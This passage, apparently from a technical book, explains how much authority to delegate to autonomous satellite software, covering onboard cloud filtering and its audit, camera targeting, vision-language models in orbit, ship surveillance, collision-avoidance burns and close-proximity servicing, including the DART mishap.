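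CloudScout's errors show a pattern. The researchers tested it on 24 difficult images of salt lakes or snowy mountains, and it classified 16 correctly. Of the 24 images, 16 counted as clear, and CloudScout wrongly rejected two of these, both of which showed ice. Clouds covered 35% of the first, an image of the Aral Sea, and the network gave it a 99% probability of being cloudy. It gave the second, an image of Lake Erie, 96%. Operators could not have saved either image by requiring 95% confidence before each deletion.

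*CloudSatNet-1* describes another onboard cloud detector, whose accuracy rose from about 90% to 94.4% when its developers left out scenes with snow and ice. If one scene in ten had snow or ice and both figures came from the same version of the detector, its accuracy on those scenes would have been about 50%, no better than chance.

A test can also miss a pattern like this altogether. CloudScout learned which images were cloudy from labels produced by another machine-learning program. If that program had labeled smoke as cloud, CloudScout would have learned the same mistake, and the test would have counted each lost smoke image as a correct rejection.

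### Keeping a way to notice mistakes

The simplest precaution is to keep a thumbnail of each rejected image. CloudScout's images are 512 pixels on a side, and shrinking them to 64 pixels on a side cuts the data by a factor of 64. Thumbnails of 560 rejected images would take up about as much space as nine full-size images. Each thumbnail pixel would be nearly 500 metres across, which is enough to show a long plume of smoke but not a small fire.

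Operators cannot recover the original image from a thumbnail, so the satellite still needs two-step deletion. If each image is 10 megabytes, storing three days of rejected images takes about 17 gigabytes.

Operators can also have the satellite send down a random sample of rejected images in full, regardless of the detector's score. A 2% sample comes to about 11 images a day, or 340 a month. If 1% of rejected images are actually clear, people would find three or four a month, enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate.

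A small random sample of rejected images is likely to miss rare mistakes. If the filter wrongly rejects four smoke images in a month, a 2% sample has only an 8% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the satellite would have to keep more than half of the images it rejects. It makes more sense to sample heavily where mistakes are likely, such as over snow or downwind of known fires, and lightly elsewhere.

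Later missions have tried to improve the detector or make better use of cloudy scenes. KP Labs' *Boosting in orbit cloud detection with AI* describes work for ESA's PhiSat-2 that included many snowy scenes. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes how a cloud detector was corrected in flight on the SpIRIT nanosatellite. People on Earth used small amounts of telemetry to label images taken in orbit, then sent the labels to the satellite. The satellite retrained the detector on those images, and the team used the same images to audit the result. This avoids sending full training images to the ground, but the satellite must keep the images that the labels describe.

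Giuffrida and colleagues acknowledge that their filter discards entire cloudy images, including parts that software on the ground might have recovered. They suggest marking clouds pixel by pixel and replacing them with plain white, which compresses well. That would preserve the clear ground between the clouds, but smoke that the network mistook for cloud would still be lost.

### Choosing where to look

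A satellite can save more by not photographing clouds than by discarding the cloudy images afterward. *Search Applications for Integrated Planning and Execution of Satellite Observations* (Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) lists an instrument on Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite that already avoids clouds in routine operation. Dynamic Targeting, the look-ahead technique behind the wildfire camera record, can also avoid clouds.

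NASA JPL first flew Dynamic Targeting in mid-July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, which tilted forward to look about 500 km ahead. As the satellite tilted back, the software identified clouds and worked out where to point for a clear view. The whole sequence took less than 90 seconds, without human involvement. If the scene is too cloudy, the software cancels the picture.

Earth's rotation also moves the target during those seconds. At 7.5 km per second, the satellite covers 500 km in about 67 seconds, while the ground at the equator moves about 31 km east. On a north–south orbit, the satellite therefore has to tilt a few degrees sideways to photograph the place it looked at.

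The July flight showed that a small satellite with one camera could complete all these steps in time. The software only avoided clouds, and JPL left the search for storms and fires to later tests. Clouds are the target in a search for storms, so the usefulness of a cloudy image could change from one week to the next, depending on the satellite's task.

Cancelling a picture is harder to audit than deleting one, because no full image exists. The look-ahead picture can serve as a thumbnail if the satellite keeps it. Operators could also have the satellite photograph one in every fifty scenes that the software judged too cloudy. Without at least one of these checks, they cannot tell how many clear scenes the satellite skipped.

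On 4 November 2026, Ubotica, the Irish company that supplied CogniSAT-6's AI payload, reported that software on a satellite had detected a vessel in the Pacific, then scheduled and carried out an observation by itself (NewsBreak, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, 2026). Adding an observation requires wider permission than cancelling a cloudy picture, because it can displace someone else's image. This one case shows that detection can lead to a new observation without intervention from the ground, but it is too little to tell how often the software would choose the wrong ship.

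### Requests in ordinary language

Satellites have begun to carry vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and reply in text. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), a paper by Delfa Victoria and colleagues, reports a test on 16 April 2026 that they believe was the first to run such a model entirely on board a satellite. Their software ran Gemma 3, a small model from Google DeepMind, on Loft Orbital's YAM-9. The software sorts each scene into a category, describes its contents and answers operators' questions about it.

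In ground tests, the model put 88.2% of 7,960 images into the right category, such as beach or residential area, and got about 940 wrong. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports that only two live captures in orbit had followed by July 2026. Even if the model described both correctly, that is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that was right half the time would get both right a quarter of the time. The flight does show that the model could at least process images from the satellite's camera without extra training on them.

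Recognising a beach is also easier than finding a particular object on it. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 28 kinds of task using satellite and aerial images, and found that they were still limited in fine detail, reasoning and robustness.

The bigger change for a delegation envelope is how operators set the target. Delfa Victoria and colleagues, quoted by Nield, explain that teaching a satellite to recognise something new used to require writing commands, revalidating the onboard software and sending up new programs. With their system, people only edit a prompt. This is much faster, but a new prompt can bypass the revalidation step. The researchers also expect more people to be able to write tasks. If the model's answer steers the camera, anyone who can change the prompt can change the target field.

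Nield gives "find me all the railway hubs in this country" as an example of a request. The software would have to decide whether a freight yard counts as a hub and where a disputed border runs. Another operator might ask for "major stations" and get different places. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) found that the wording of a prompt materially affected how well a model located parts of a spacecraft in pictures. Operators should expect the same problem with pictures of Earth until tests show otherwise.

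One remedy is to let people write freely but have the satellite act only on a structured version. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which concerns spacecraft rendezvous, a language model turns a command in everyday language into a set of fields, and a program checks them against fixed rules. If the program finds errors, the model must correct only the fields that contain them and add no intention that the operator did not state.

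For an imaging satellite, software might translate "watch for boats hanging around the cable" into a search for vessels over 50 metres long, within 2 km of a named cable, seen in the same place in two images at least 30 minutes apart. The operator can then see that the search leaves out small boats and can't find a match from a single image. Operators should approve the translated instruction, test it on stored images and give it a version number before it is allowed to steer a camera. Permission to write a new prompt should be separate from permission to use an approved one.

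### When the target is a person

Turning a camera 12 degrees uses the same battery charge whether it photographs a forest or a boat full of refugees. A limit on changes to the satellite does not account for the difference, because the harm falls on people on the ground, who have usually not agreed to the picture and may never learn of it.

Evertiq's *Ubotica raises $11M to scale real-time maritime intelligence* (2026) reports that Ubotica sells its maritime service to governments and maritime agencies. IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security* (2026) describes a related project in the North Sea, in which AI detects vessels, analyses their movements and flags behaviour that may threaten cables or wind farms. A flag can trigger more observations and, where necessary, an inspection by boat. Protecting cables is legitimate, but a crew that stopped to repair an engine could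 look much like one preparing to cut a cable.

A wrong flag is harder to catch when the alert arrives before the image. In a test near Singapore, alerts reached operators in about 20 minutes while the original images arrived days later, according to Exame's *Satélites que pensam* (2026), which cites Forbes. A patrol could therefore stop a ship long before anyone on the ground had seen the image behind the alert. If the satellite sent a small crop of the image around the ship with the alert, people could check it before acting.

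Repeated pictures can also reveal more than any single one, such as where a fishing crew works and whom it meets. Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time* says Loft Orbital has 12 satellites and needs 50 to 100 for global coverage, so closer tracking may become practical if the fleet grows.

Operators can exclude people and small boats from the envelope's target field, except in an approved search and rescue. They can also limit how often the software may return to the same ship, perhaps to twice in 24 hours across all satellites, and refer any further request to a named person. Following a ship or a group of people should rank as a much more serious action than an ordinary turn of the camera, because an alert can lead to a search or an arrest that nobody can undo.

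### An envelope for deleting images

The record below is for the satellite that takes 1,000 images a day. The settings are invented.

| Field | Setting for deleting images |
|---|---|
| Target | Routine survey images of European farmland; never fault records, customers' orders, the audit sample or scenes within 50 km of a listed fire |
| Action class | Mark an image for deletion and later erase it; no erasing of thumbnails or logs |
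| Change limit | At most 600 images and 6 gigabytes in any 24 hours |
| Validity window | 1 May to 31 July; for each image, from three days after an operator acknowledges its thumbnail |
| Information condition | Cloud score of at least 0.95; no snow on the latest weekly map; camera passed that day's self-test |
| Ground-authority trigger | Refer to the ground if an operator objects, the infrared band shows a hot spot, or the software has marked ten images of one place in a row |

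The satellite keeps images by default. If nobody acknowledges the thumbnails, the three-day period never begins and storage slowly fills. Keeping everything then becomes the worse choice, because only about one rejected image in 100 is clear, compared with one new image in three. As a contingency, operators could therefore let the satellite erase the oldest marked images once storage is 90% full, while keeping their thumbnails and the audit sample.

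Suppose smoke drifts 80 km from a fire in June and covers most of an image of farmland. The cloud score is 0.97, the fire is too far away for the exclusion to apply, and the image contains no hot spot, so the satellite marks it for deletion. At the next pass, an operator checking the thumbnails notices a grey streak that widens from one edge, and objects. The satellite keeps the image and sends it down in full. If the satellite had followed CloudScout's yes-or-no answer alone, nobody would have known that the image showed smoke.

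## Avoiding collisions

Two objects that collide in low orbit often meet at several kilometres per second, and the debris can threaten every satellite that crosses its path. Operators therefore move satellites to avoid a dangerous *conjunction*, a predicted close pass between two objects. Software that manoeuvres when it shouldn't, or fails to when it should, can destroy another operator's satellite, whereas a wrong decision about a photograph only loses an image.

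### From warning to burn

American operators usually start with a screening by the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US military unit that tracks objects in orbit. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes the process. The operator sends the squadron an ephemeris, which is a table of the satellite's predicted positions, including any planned burns. The squadron places an imaginary volume around the satellite, moves it along the predicted path and looks for catalogued objects whose volumes overlap it. It does this every eight hours, typically looking a week ahead.

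For each close pass it finds, the squadron sends the operator a conjunction data message, which gives both objects' estimated positions and velocities at closest approach and the likely errors in them. The operator uses these to calculate the probability of a collision. The formula for a direct hit needs one more term when the objects are expected to miss by a distance *m*:

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-m^2/2\sigma^2}$$

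*R* is the sum of the objects' radii and σ is the typical error in their relative position. Suppose *R* is 5 metres and the predicted miss distance is 200 metres.

| Error, σ | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 in 82,000 |
| 140 m | 1 in 4,350 |
| 50 m | 1 in 600,000 |

The predicted miss distance is the same in all three rows. As tracking improves, the collision probability first rises, because the other object is more likely to be near the satellite, and then falls, because a collision would require an unusually large error in the predicted positions. A low probability early on may therefore mean only that the objects' positions are poorly known.

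The formula's accuracy also depends on the position errors that operators report. If the predicted miss is 300 metres and an operator claims an error of 50 metres, the calculated probability of collision is about 1 in 13 billion, but if the true error is 200 metres, the probability is about 1 in 10,000. In a half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) complains that some operators understate their errors, and that some operators' ephemerides show physically implausible paths for satellites in stable orbits.

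If the probability of a collision exceeds the operator's threshold, engineers choose a burn and have the new path screened, because a burn that avoids one object may bring the satellite close to another. They share the new path with other operators, usually by publishing it, and the satellite then carries out the burn. More of these steps can take place on board.

| Step | Conventional practice | Starlink | NASA's Starling test |
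|---|---|---|---|
| Find close passes | Ground | Ground, then rechecked on board | Ground |
| Calculate the probability | Ground | On board | On board |
| Choose a burn | Ground | On board | On board |
| Check for new conjunctions | Ground | On board, using warnings from the ground | Ground |
| Notify others | Ground | Satellite sends its plan down; ground shares it | Ground |
| Carry out the burn | On board, when commanded | On board | On board, once the ground clears it |

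OB-ASTRA, an ESA-funded system, would also move the search for conjunctions and the coordination between spacecraft from the ground to the satellite, though it could still use warnings from the ground (ESA, 2026).

### How Starlink satellites decide

SpaceX's Starlink is the largest example of automated avoidance. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, some of them SpaceX engineers, explains how it worked at the time. SpaceX asked for screenings of a very large volume around each satellite, so that the resulting messages covered most nearby objects, including some that would matter only if the satellite moved. It then sent those messages to the satellite.

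About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and looks 48 hours ahead. If the satellite will drift out of its assigned box, the software plans a burn to keep it in. It then compares the planned path with the stored messages and, if a pass is too risky, changes the plan until the path is safe enough. The routine planner may change only the part of the plan more than 12 hours ahead. Within 12 hours, only the avoidance software may change the plan, so other operators can rely on the published path unless the satellite has to avoid a collision.

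The satellite manoeuvres without asking for human approval, but people chose the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre. Most operators act when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Newman and Hejduk. SpaceX now uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower, and additional rules based on the miss distance. Under those rules, its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. If a person took five minutes to approve each one, SpaceX would need four people on duty at all times.

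The operator of a large fleet has good reason to use a lower threshold. Suppose each satellite takes no action on ten close passes a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision. One satellite would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which its owner might accept, but a fleet of 10,000 would average about one collision a year. SpaceX's averages imply that its fleet is nearly that large.

But a low threshold causes many unnecessary burns when tracking is poor. With the 5-metre radius from the earlier example and an error of 1 km, a satellite using SpaceX's threshold would move for any predicted miss under about 2.7 km. With an error of 50 metres, it would move only for misses under 220 metres, not much more than the 140 metres for the usual threshold.

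The number of manoeuvres is therefore a poor measure of danger. The count has risen by 39% from 148,696 in the previous half-year (*Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Space.com), but part of the rise could come from a larger fleet or more traffic. An earlier rise is even harder to interpret because SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring (de Selding, *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*). SpaceX has asked the FCC to require the same reports from other operators, whose figures would at least allow a comparison.

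### Waiting or acting

An operator who waits gets better information, and most warnings turn out to need no action. But a later burn has to be larger because the satellite has less time to drift. Moving a satellite 1 km along its track takes a velocity change of about 7 mm/s eight orbits before the predicted close approach, and 29 mm/s two orbits before.

If the satellite only had to make that burn, waiting would use less propellant on average when fewer than one in four warnings persisted. For example, if one in ten did, waiting would use an average of 2.9 mm/s per warning instead of 7.3. But the satellite must also return to its slot. If the return takes eight orbits, the whole manoeuvre uses 29 mm/s with an early burn and 73 mm/s with a late one, so waiting saves propellant on average when fewer than two in five warnings persist.

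Time is often a tighter limit than propellant. Eight orbits before a close approach, operators have 12 hours 40 minutes left, and a satellite that contacts the ground every three hours has four contacts remaining. Two orbits before, they have 3 hours 10 minutes and may have only one contact. If that contact fails, they can't send a burn command or correct a burn that went wrong.

The squadron screens every eight hours and a satellite may miss one round, so Newman and Hejduk advise operators of automated satellites to share a planned burn 16 hours before carrying it out. The plan for a burn eight orbits before a close pass would have to be ready nearly 29 hours before the pass, and the plan for a burn two orbits before it would have to be ready about 19 hours before. An operator who wants to base the burn on later tracking data needs someone who can screen the new path quickly.

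Faster services have begun to appear. In May 2025, the US government's traffic coordination system began offering its test users on-request screening with results in minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Highlights* (2025). Starlink runs a free service that usually returns results in less than a minute.

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 that required a quick response. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite, whose operator did not share its planned path. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted miss distance shrank to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change with the star trackers on its own fleet, which also record objects passing through their view. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the detection.

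SpaceX argues that the avoidance might have failed if it had required human approval. This is the company's own account of one event, and an operator with a constant link to the satellite could have approved a burn in minutes. The argument is much stronger for a satellite that contacts the ground only once every three hours. If it burned four hours ahead of the predicted close approach, it would need a velocity change of about 23 mm/s to move 1 km along its track. If it had to wait three more hours for approval, it would need about 74 mm/s.

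### When both satellites move

Suppose two satellites on crossing orbits are due to reach the same point at the same moment. If one burns forward and arrives 0.13 seconds late, or 1 km behind, they miss each other by about 700 metres where the orbits cross at right angles. If both make the same burn, they arrive equally late and are on course to collide again, although either burn alone would have prevented the collision.

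Agreeing which satellite should dodge doesn't remove all the risk, because the other might make a routine burn at the same time, as Hejduk and colleagues point out. NASA and SpaceX therefore agreed that SpaceX does all the dodging, while NASA publishes its planned burns at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. This works, but Hejduk and colleagues doubt that it would suit many large automated constellations, since one side makes every manoeuvre and the other can't change its plans.

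SpaceX uses a different arrangement for satellites that pass through its orbits on their way up or down. The passing satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision until shortly before the closest approach, when SpaceX takes over. If the passing satellite does too little or nothing at all, the SpaceX satellite can still move. Separating their turns also makes the two satellites less likely to move at the same time.

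#### Aeolus in 2019

Many operators still coordinate by phone and email. This failed in September 2019, when ESA's Aeolus satellite was due to pass close to a SpaceX Starlink satellite. According to SpaceX's statement, the two teams last exchanged emails on 28 August, when the probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000 and both judged that neither satellite needed to move. US Air Force updates later raised the probability to about 1 in 590. SpaceX said a bug in its on-call paging system had kept its operator from seeing the messages about the increase.

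ESA announced that it had moved Aeolus on 2 September, about half an orbit before the close pass. SpaceX reported a failure in the system for alerting its staff, though some retellings blame Starlink's automatic avoidance system. SpaceX added that if its operator had seen the messages, it would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. ESA warned that avoiding collisions by hand would become impossible as constellations grew.

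#### What Starling tested

NASA's Starling mission has four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, and it flew at the edge of the orbits that Starlink uses. In an extended mission, Starling 1.5, NASA and SpaceX tested a way for two automated fleets to coordinate. Each operator sends its planned paths to a shared screening service, which was required to return results in less than a minute. An operator can submit a path to see what close approaches it would cause, or declare it as the path its satellite will fly.

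For each serious conjunction, the service shows whether an operator has claimed responsibility for moving, refused it, or done neither. An operator might refuse because its satellite has no working thrusters or because the warning came too late for it to act. The other operator then knows that it should move. If neither has responded and time is running out, either can claim the manoeuvre. In the Aeolus case, a display like this would have shown ESA that SpaceX had not taken responsibility, though SpaceX's staff might still not have looked at it.

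NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility for handling a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then resolved it by planning and carrying out a manoeuvre by itself. This shows that the whole sequence can work between two operators' satellites, but NASA does not say how often it worked or failed. The plan that Hejduk and colleagues published before the test also limited the danger. It lowered the threshold so that low-risk passes would count as serious, left people to handle any real risk by hand, and let the people monitoring the system stop it.

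#### Who gives way

There are no broadly agreed rules for responding to a predicted collision, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, by Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues. A simple traffic rule would seem easier than claims and refusals, but SpaceX's July 2026 filing still describes arrangements with individual operators.

The Starling team decided against having a central service assign responsibility. Pairs of operators have negotiated exceptions to even the least controversial rule, that a satellite passing through a constellation should give way. Several countries are building their own traffic centres and are unlikely to accept one set of rules. The team also considered having the service reject any new path that caused a conjunction. That would put the burden on whichever operator updated its path last and discourage the frequent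 updates that everyone needs.

When claims are voluntary and one operator must commit 24 hours ahead while another can wait until 12, the second can avoid ever moving by staying silent. Hejduk and colleagues accept this and expect licensing authorities to issue guidance on sharing the burden fairly. The service keeps a record of every response, so those authorities could check whether an operator had been leaving others to move.

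### An envelope for an avoidance burn

The record below is for the satellite with small thrusters and a ground pass every three hours. The settings are invented.

| Field | Setting for avoidance burns |
|---|---|
| Target | Any catalogued object named in a current conjunction warning, except a crewed spacecraft |
| Action class | One burn forward or backward along the orbit, then the burns needed to return |
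| Change limit | 3 cm/s for the first burn and 8 cm/s including the return; at most 1 km along the orbit at closest approach |
| Validity window | No end date; first burn between eight and two orbits before closest approach, return burns up to 24 hours after it |
| Information condition | Other object tracked within 24 hours; σ under 300 metres; probability above 1 in 10,000; a screening under eight hours old shows that the burn brings every pass in the next 48 hours below 1 in 100,000 |
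| Ground-authority trigger | Refer to the ground if the other satellite can manoeuvre and its operator has claimed responsibility or still has time to reply |

Suppose a close approach is due at 20:00. At the 06:00 ground pass, the satellite receives a warning with a predicted miss of 200 metres and an error of 140 metres, which makes the probability of collision 1 in 4,350. The software chooses a forward burn of 15 mm/s at 13:40, four orbits before the approach, and sends the plan down before the ground pass ends. Ground control has the new path screened, publishes it and asks the other operator to claim or refuse the manoeuvre by 08:30.

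If the other operator claims the manoeuvre, ground controllers send a hold at 09:00, and the satellite keeps to its old path. If the satellite doesn't acknowledge the hold at 09:00 or 12:00, they tell the other operator to expect the burn as published and plan around it. If the other operator has not moved its satellite by 15:00, ground controllers can release the hold. The satellite can still burn at 16:50, two orbits before the closest approach, with a velocity change of 29 mm/s.

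If the other operator refuses or does not answer, the trigger no longer applies after 08:30. Ground control sends the satellite the screening result at 09:00 and the latest tracking data at 12:00, and the satellite burns at 13:40 if the conditions still hold. It reports the burn at 15:00, when people can check the new path and command a correction if the other satellite has moved as well.

Moving is a sensible default because most silent operators probably won't move. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the other satellite moves unannounced, and that half of such moves would restore the original risk despite the burn. The chance of a collision is then about 1 in 174,000 if the satellite burns and about 1 in 4,600 if it stays put. Staying put is safer only if the other satellite is more than two-thirds likely to move. That could be true of a satellite in an automated constellation, so operators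 should agree in advance with the owners of such constellations about who moves, and put any exception in the record.

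## Manoeuvring close to another spacecraft

A spacecraft that inspects, refuels or removes another, called a *servicer*, has to approach it and so cannot rely on distance for safety. A servicer needs the narrowest envelope of any spacecraft in this field, partly because there is little time to react. Moving at the speed limit in the run-time assurance example (0.05 m/s plus 0.002 per second times the distance), it covers the last 10 metres in less than three minutes, while the gap between ground passes can be three hours.

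The target may also belong to someone else. Even a slow bump can snap off a solar panel or set the target spinning, though it will not shatter a satellite as a high-speed collision does. *JERG-2-026*, JAXA's safety standard for these missions, covers debris from collisions and damage to the equipment a satellite needs to avoid becoming debris, such as the means to leave orbit at the end of its life. It does not cover the loss of either spacecraft's mission, so the owners have to agree on how to handle that risk.

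### Cooperative, passive and tumbling targets

A *cooperative* target helps the servicer. NextSat, the target in a 2007 test, carried reflectors for the servicer's laser, controlled its own attitude and had a radio link to the servicer, though it had no thrusters. A *passive* target gives no help but turns slowly or not at all. JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024) reports that engineers do not know such a target's exact shape or how its surface reflects light, and that sunlight reflected from Earth can interfere with the servicer's sensors.

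A tumbling target is much harder, because the servicer has to circle it to stay in front of the same part. At 15 metres from a target that turns once every six minutes (1 degree per second), the servicer must move sideways at 26 cm/s and keep thrusting inward to curve its path. This uses about 27 cm/s of delta-v every minute, so a reserve of 10 m/s would last 36 minutes. If the target turned at 3 degrees per second, the same reserve would last four minutes.

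A cooperative target can start to tumble if its attitude control fails. Operators should therefore include a limit on the target's measured rotation in the envelope, whatever the owner says about the target's condition.

### The stages of an approach

Operators divide an approach into phases separated by hold points, where the servicer waits until conditions are met or it receives permission. The limits below are invented examples for a servicer approaching a spent rocket stage from behind in a 95-minute orbit. Distances are between the centres of the two spacecraft, except in the last metre.

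| Stage | Permitted moves | Top speed relative to target | What the servicer must know | Who lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far rendezvous, beyond 5 km | Burns whose paths miss the target by at least 1 km | 20 m/s | Both orbits from ground tracking, then the target's direction from a camera | Operators approve the plan; software times the burns |
| Entry to the controlled zone, 5 km to 500 m | One planned transfer at a time | 1 m/s | Measured distance that agrees with ground tracking | Operators, after telling the target's owner |
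| Hold points at 500 m and 20 m | Small corrections to stay in place | 2 cm/s | Distance from two independent sensors | Operators release the servicer from each hold |
| Inspection | Circling on an approved path, at least 50 m away | 12 cm/s | Distance, and the target's rotation | Operators, once for each set of circuits |
| Final approach from 20 m | A straight line to one fitting | 5 cm/s | Where the fitting is and which way it faces | A named operator, with the owner's agreement, for each attempt |
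| Contact | Thrusters off, gripper closes | 1 cm/s | Alignment, and signals from touch sensors | Same approval as the final approach |
| Retreat | A path that people checked beforehand | Set by the path | Enough to choose the right path | Nobody; software may retreat at any time before the gripper closes |

The servicer needs permission to move closer to the target but can retreat without it. An unnecessary retreat uses propellant and delays the work by a few days, but a servicer that waits for permission to retreat may hit the target before permission arrives.

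Spacecraft that visit the International Space Station already follow strict, detailed requirements. *In Your Space* (Reesman and Rogers, 2018), a paper from the Aerospace Corporation, proposes applying that approach across the industry. It suggests that the United States lead by specifying criteria for keep-out zones, the right level of ground intervention and procedures for telling other operators when something goes wrong. A later international standard, ISO (2022), includes practices for avoiding collisions at close range and notifying third parties.

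### Keep-out zones

A *keep-out zone* is a region around the target that the servicer must not enter unintentionally. JAXA lets the zone have any shape but requires operators to allow for errors in the estimated orbit and attitude. A servicer has to enter the zone to dock, and that entry counts as intentional if the servicer has specific permission for it.

For a round zone, operators can add up four distances:

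$$K = r_t + r_s + e + s\,t_r$$

Here $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the distances from each spacecraft's centre to its farthest part, $e$ is the largest likely error in the distance between them, $s$ is the closing speed and $t_r$ is the time the servicer takes to detect a problem and respond. A rocket stage 11 metres long and 4 metres across extends about 6 metres from its centre. If the distance error is 5 metres and the servicer extends 1 metre from its centre, closes at 5 cm/s and takes a minute to detect a problem and respond, the zone's radius is about 15 metres.

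If a sensor fault raises the error to 50 metres, the zone's radius grows to 60 metres and the hold point at 20 metres falls inside it. The servicer should then retreat, even though neither spacecraft has moved.

### What happens if the thrusters stop

A path has *passive safety* if the servicer would avoid a collision even after its thrusters stopped working. Operators can check this with the standard equations for the motion of one object near another in a circular orbit. Suppose the servicer is behind its target in the same orbit and moving towards it at speed $v$ when the thrusters fail. After time $t$, it has moved forward and upward by

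$$\text{forward} = \frac{v}{n}\,(4\sin nt - 3nt), \qquad \text{up} = \frac{2v}{n}\,(1 - \cos nt)$$

where $n$ is $2\pi$ divided by the time for one orbit. Because of its extra forward speed, the servicer rises into a larger, slower orbit. After about 11 minutes it stops gaining on the target, and then it falls behind.

If the servicer's thrusters fail when it is 100 metres from the target and approaching at 10 cm/s, it comes no closer than about 66 metres, so that path is passively safe. If they fail at 20 metres and 5 cm/s, it passes 7.7 metres from the target's centre after five minutes. The two spacecraft can touch when their centres are 7 metres apart, so an error of 5 metres could easily mean a collision. The final approach is therefore safe only while the thrusters work.

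A slower approach is safer if the thrusters fail. If they failed as the servicer left the 20-metre hold point at 1 cm/s, it would stay at least 16 metres from the target. But at that speed the approach would take about half an hour, three times as long as a ground pass.

Approaching from below has a different advantage, which is that the servicer falls away from its target if the thrusters fail. If they fail while it is holding 20 metres below, then ten minutes later it is about 33 metres below the target and 6 metres ahead. However, the servicer must keep thrusting to hold that position because it is in a slightly lower orbit. This uses about 42 cm/s per orbit, more than the 90-day allowance of 30 cm/s in the earlier example.

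For inspection, operators can choose a path that needs almost no thrust. A servicer can circle its target once per orbit on an ellipse twice as long as it is high, for instance 50 metres above and below the target and 100 metres ahead and behind. If its thrusters fail, it keeps circling. A speed error of 1 mm/s along the orbit would shift the ellipse by 17 metres per orbit, so the servicer would stay outside a 15-metre zone for nearly eight hours. Such a path also protects the target if the whole servicer fails, as Starfish Space's Otter did in 2026.

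### When backing away leads to a collision

A servicer behind its target can still reach it after burning backward to abort. Suppose the servicer is at the 500-metre hold and makes a backward burn of 2.9 cm/s. It moves back about 13 metres in 11 minutes. But the burn has put it in a lower, faster orbit, so it then starts to catch up, and it arrives at the target 95 minutes after the burn.

Doubling the burn to 5.8 cm/s would carry the servicer past the target, to about 500 metres ahead after one orbit. But if one of two thrusters failed and halved the burn, the servicer would be on the collision path again. A forward burn of 2.9 cm/s is better. The servicer gains 13 metres at first, then drops back until it is a kilometre behind the target, and it would still drop back with half the thrust.

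At 20 metres from the target, a forward burn meant to prevent a collision could cause one. A backward burn of 10 cm/s takes the servicer about 150 metres beneath the target after 21 minutes and 1.7 km ahead of it after one orbit. The right abort therefore depends on the servicer's position and motion. Operators need to check each abort trajectory over at least several orbits, both with thrusters working normally and with weak ones, and look for other satellites along its path. They also need to reserve enough propellant for the abort.

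### DART and the safeguard that shared its error

DART, the NASA spacecraft that hit the MUBLCOM satellite in April 2005, had planned hold points and a collision-avoidance system. Its designers left out a command receiver because they thought that suited a demonstration of autonomy. According to NASA, ground staff noticed odd navigation readings early in the flight and later saw DART using far more propellant than expected, but could not intervene.

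The 0.6 m/s error in DART's velocity reading led to its repeated resets. The error was a known bug, but the team never installed the fix. Most members did not know that the software used the reading, and the simulated receiver in their tests measured velocity perfectly.

The requirements said that the software should tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 m/s. It could not handle errors a third that size, partly because a change shortly before launch made it give more weight to its own estimate than to the measurements. Nobody tested the change properly. When investigators reran test data with the old setting, the cycle of resets stopped.

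DART's thrusters kept correcting errors that did not exist, and used so much propellant that DART ended its planned 24-hour mission after about 11 hours. About 30% of the propellant was still in the tank, because the software also overestimated how fast DART was using it. DART began its departure 3 minutes 49 seconds after colliding with MUBLCOM, having met none of its 14 objectives for close operations. The collision left MUBLCOM in a slightly higher orbit, apparently without serious damage, and it worked again after resetting itself.

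If DART was already closing at 1.5 m/s when its collision-avoidance system activated, 83 seconds before impact, it was about 125 metres away. Slowing by 1 cm/s every second would have stopped it in 113 metres. DART therefore probably had the time and propellant to avoid the collision, but the collision-avoidance system relied on the same faulty estimate as the guidance software.

A safeguard that uses the controller's estimate can catch a bad decision, such as a command to go too fast, but not an error in the estimate itself. DART's software wrongly calculated that the spacecraft was 130 metres from its target and retreating, and another measurement could have revealed the error. For example, a simple program could have checked whether the target was growing in a camera's view, since an object 1 metre wide fills 0.4 degrees of the view at 130 metres and 5.7 degrees at 10 metres.

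The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision-avoidance sensors that are completely independent of the main navigation sensors. They also found that engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly.

Software that uses two independent measurements needs a rule for when they disagree. Hitomi's software rejected the star tracker's correct measurement and kept its own wrong estimate. A servicer has an easier option because it does not need to determine which measurement is right. If one sensor puts the target at 130 metres and the other at 10, the servicer can retreat on a path that is safe in both cases and let people investigate.

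DART's resets could also have served as a trigger. They occurred once every three minutes, so DART would have exceeded a limit of three per hour within about ten minutes, hours before the collision. DART had no command receiver and could not have received an answer from the ground, but the trigger could have started the departure already in its program.

### How Orbital Express earned fewer approvals

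Two years later, the US defence research agency DARPA flew Orbital Express, in which a servicer called ASTRO practised on NextSat. ASTRO carried a version of the NASA laser sensor that DART had used.

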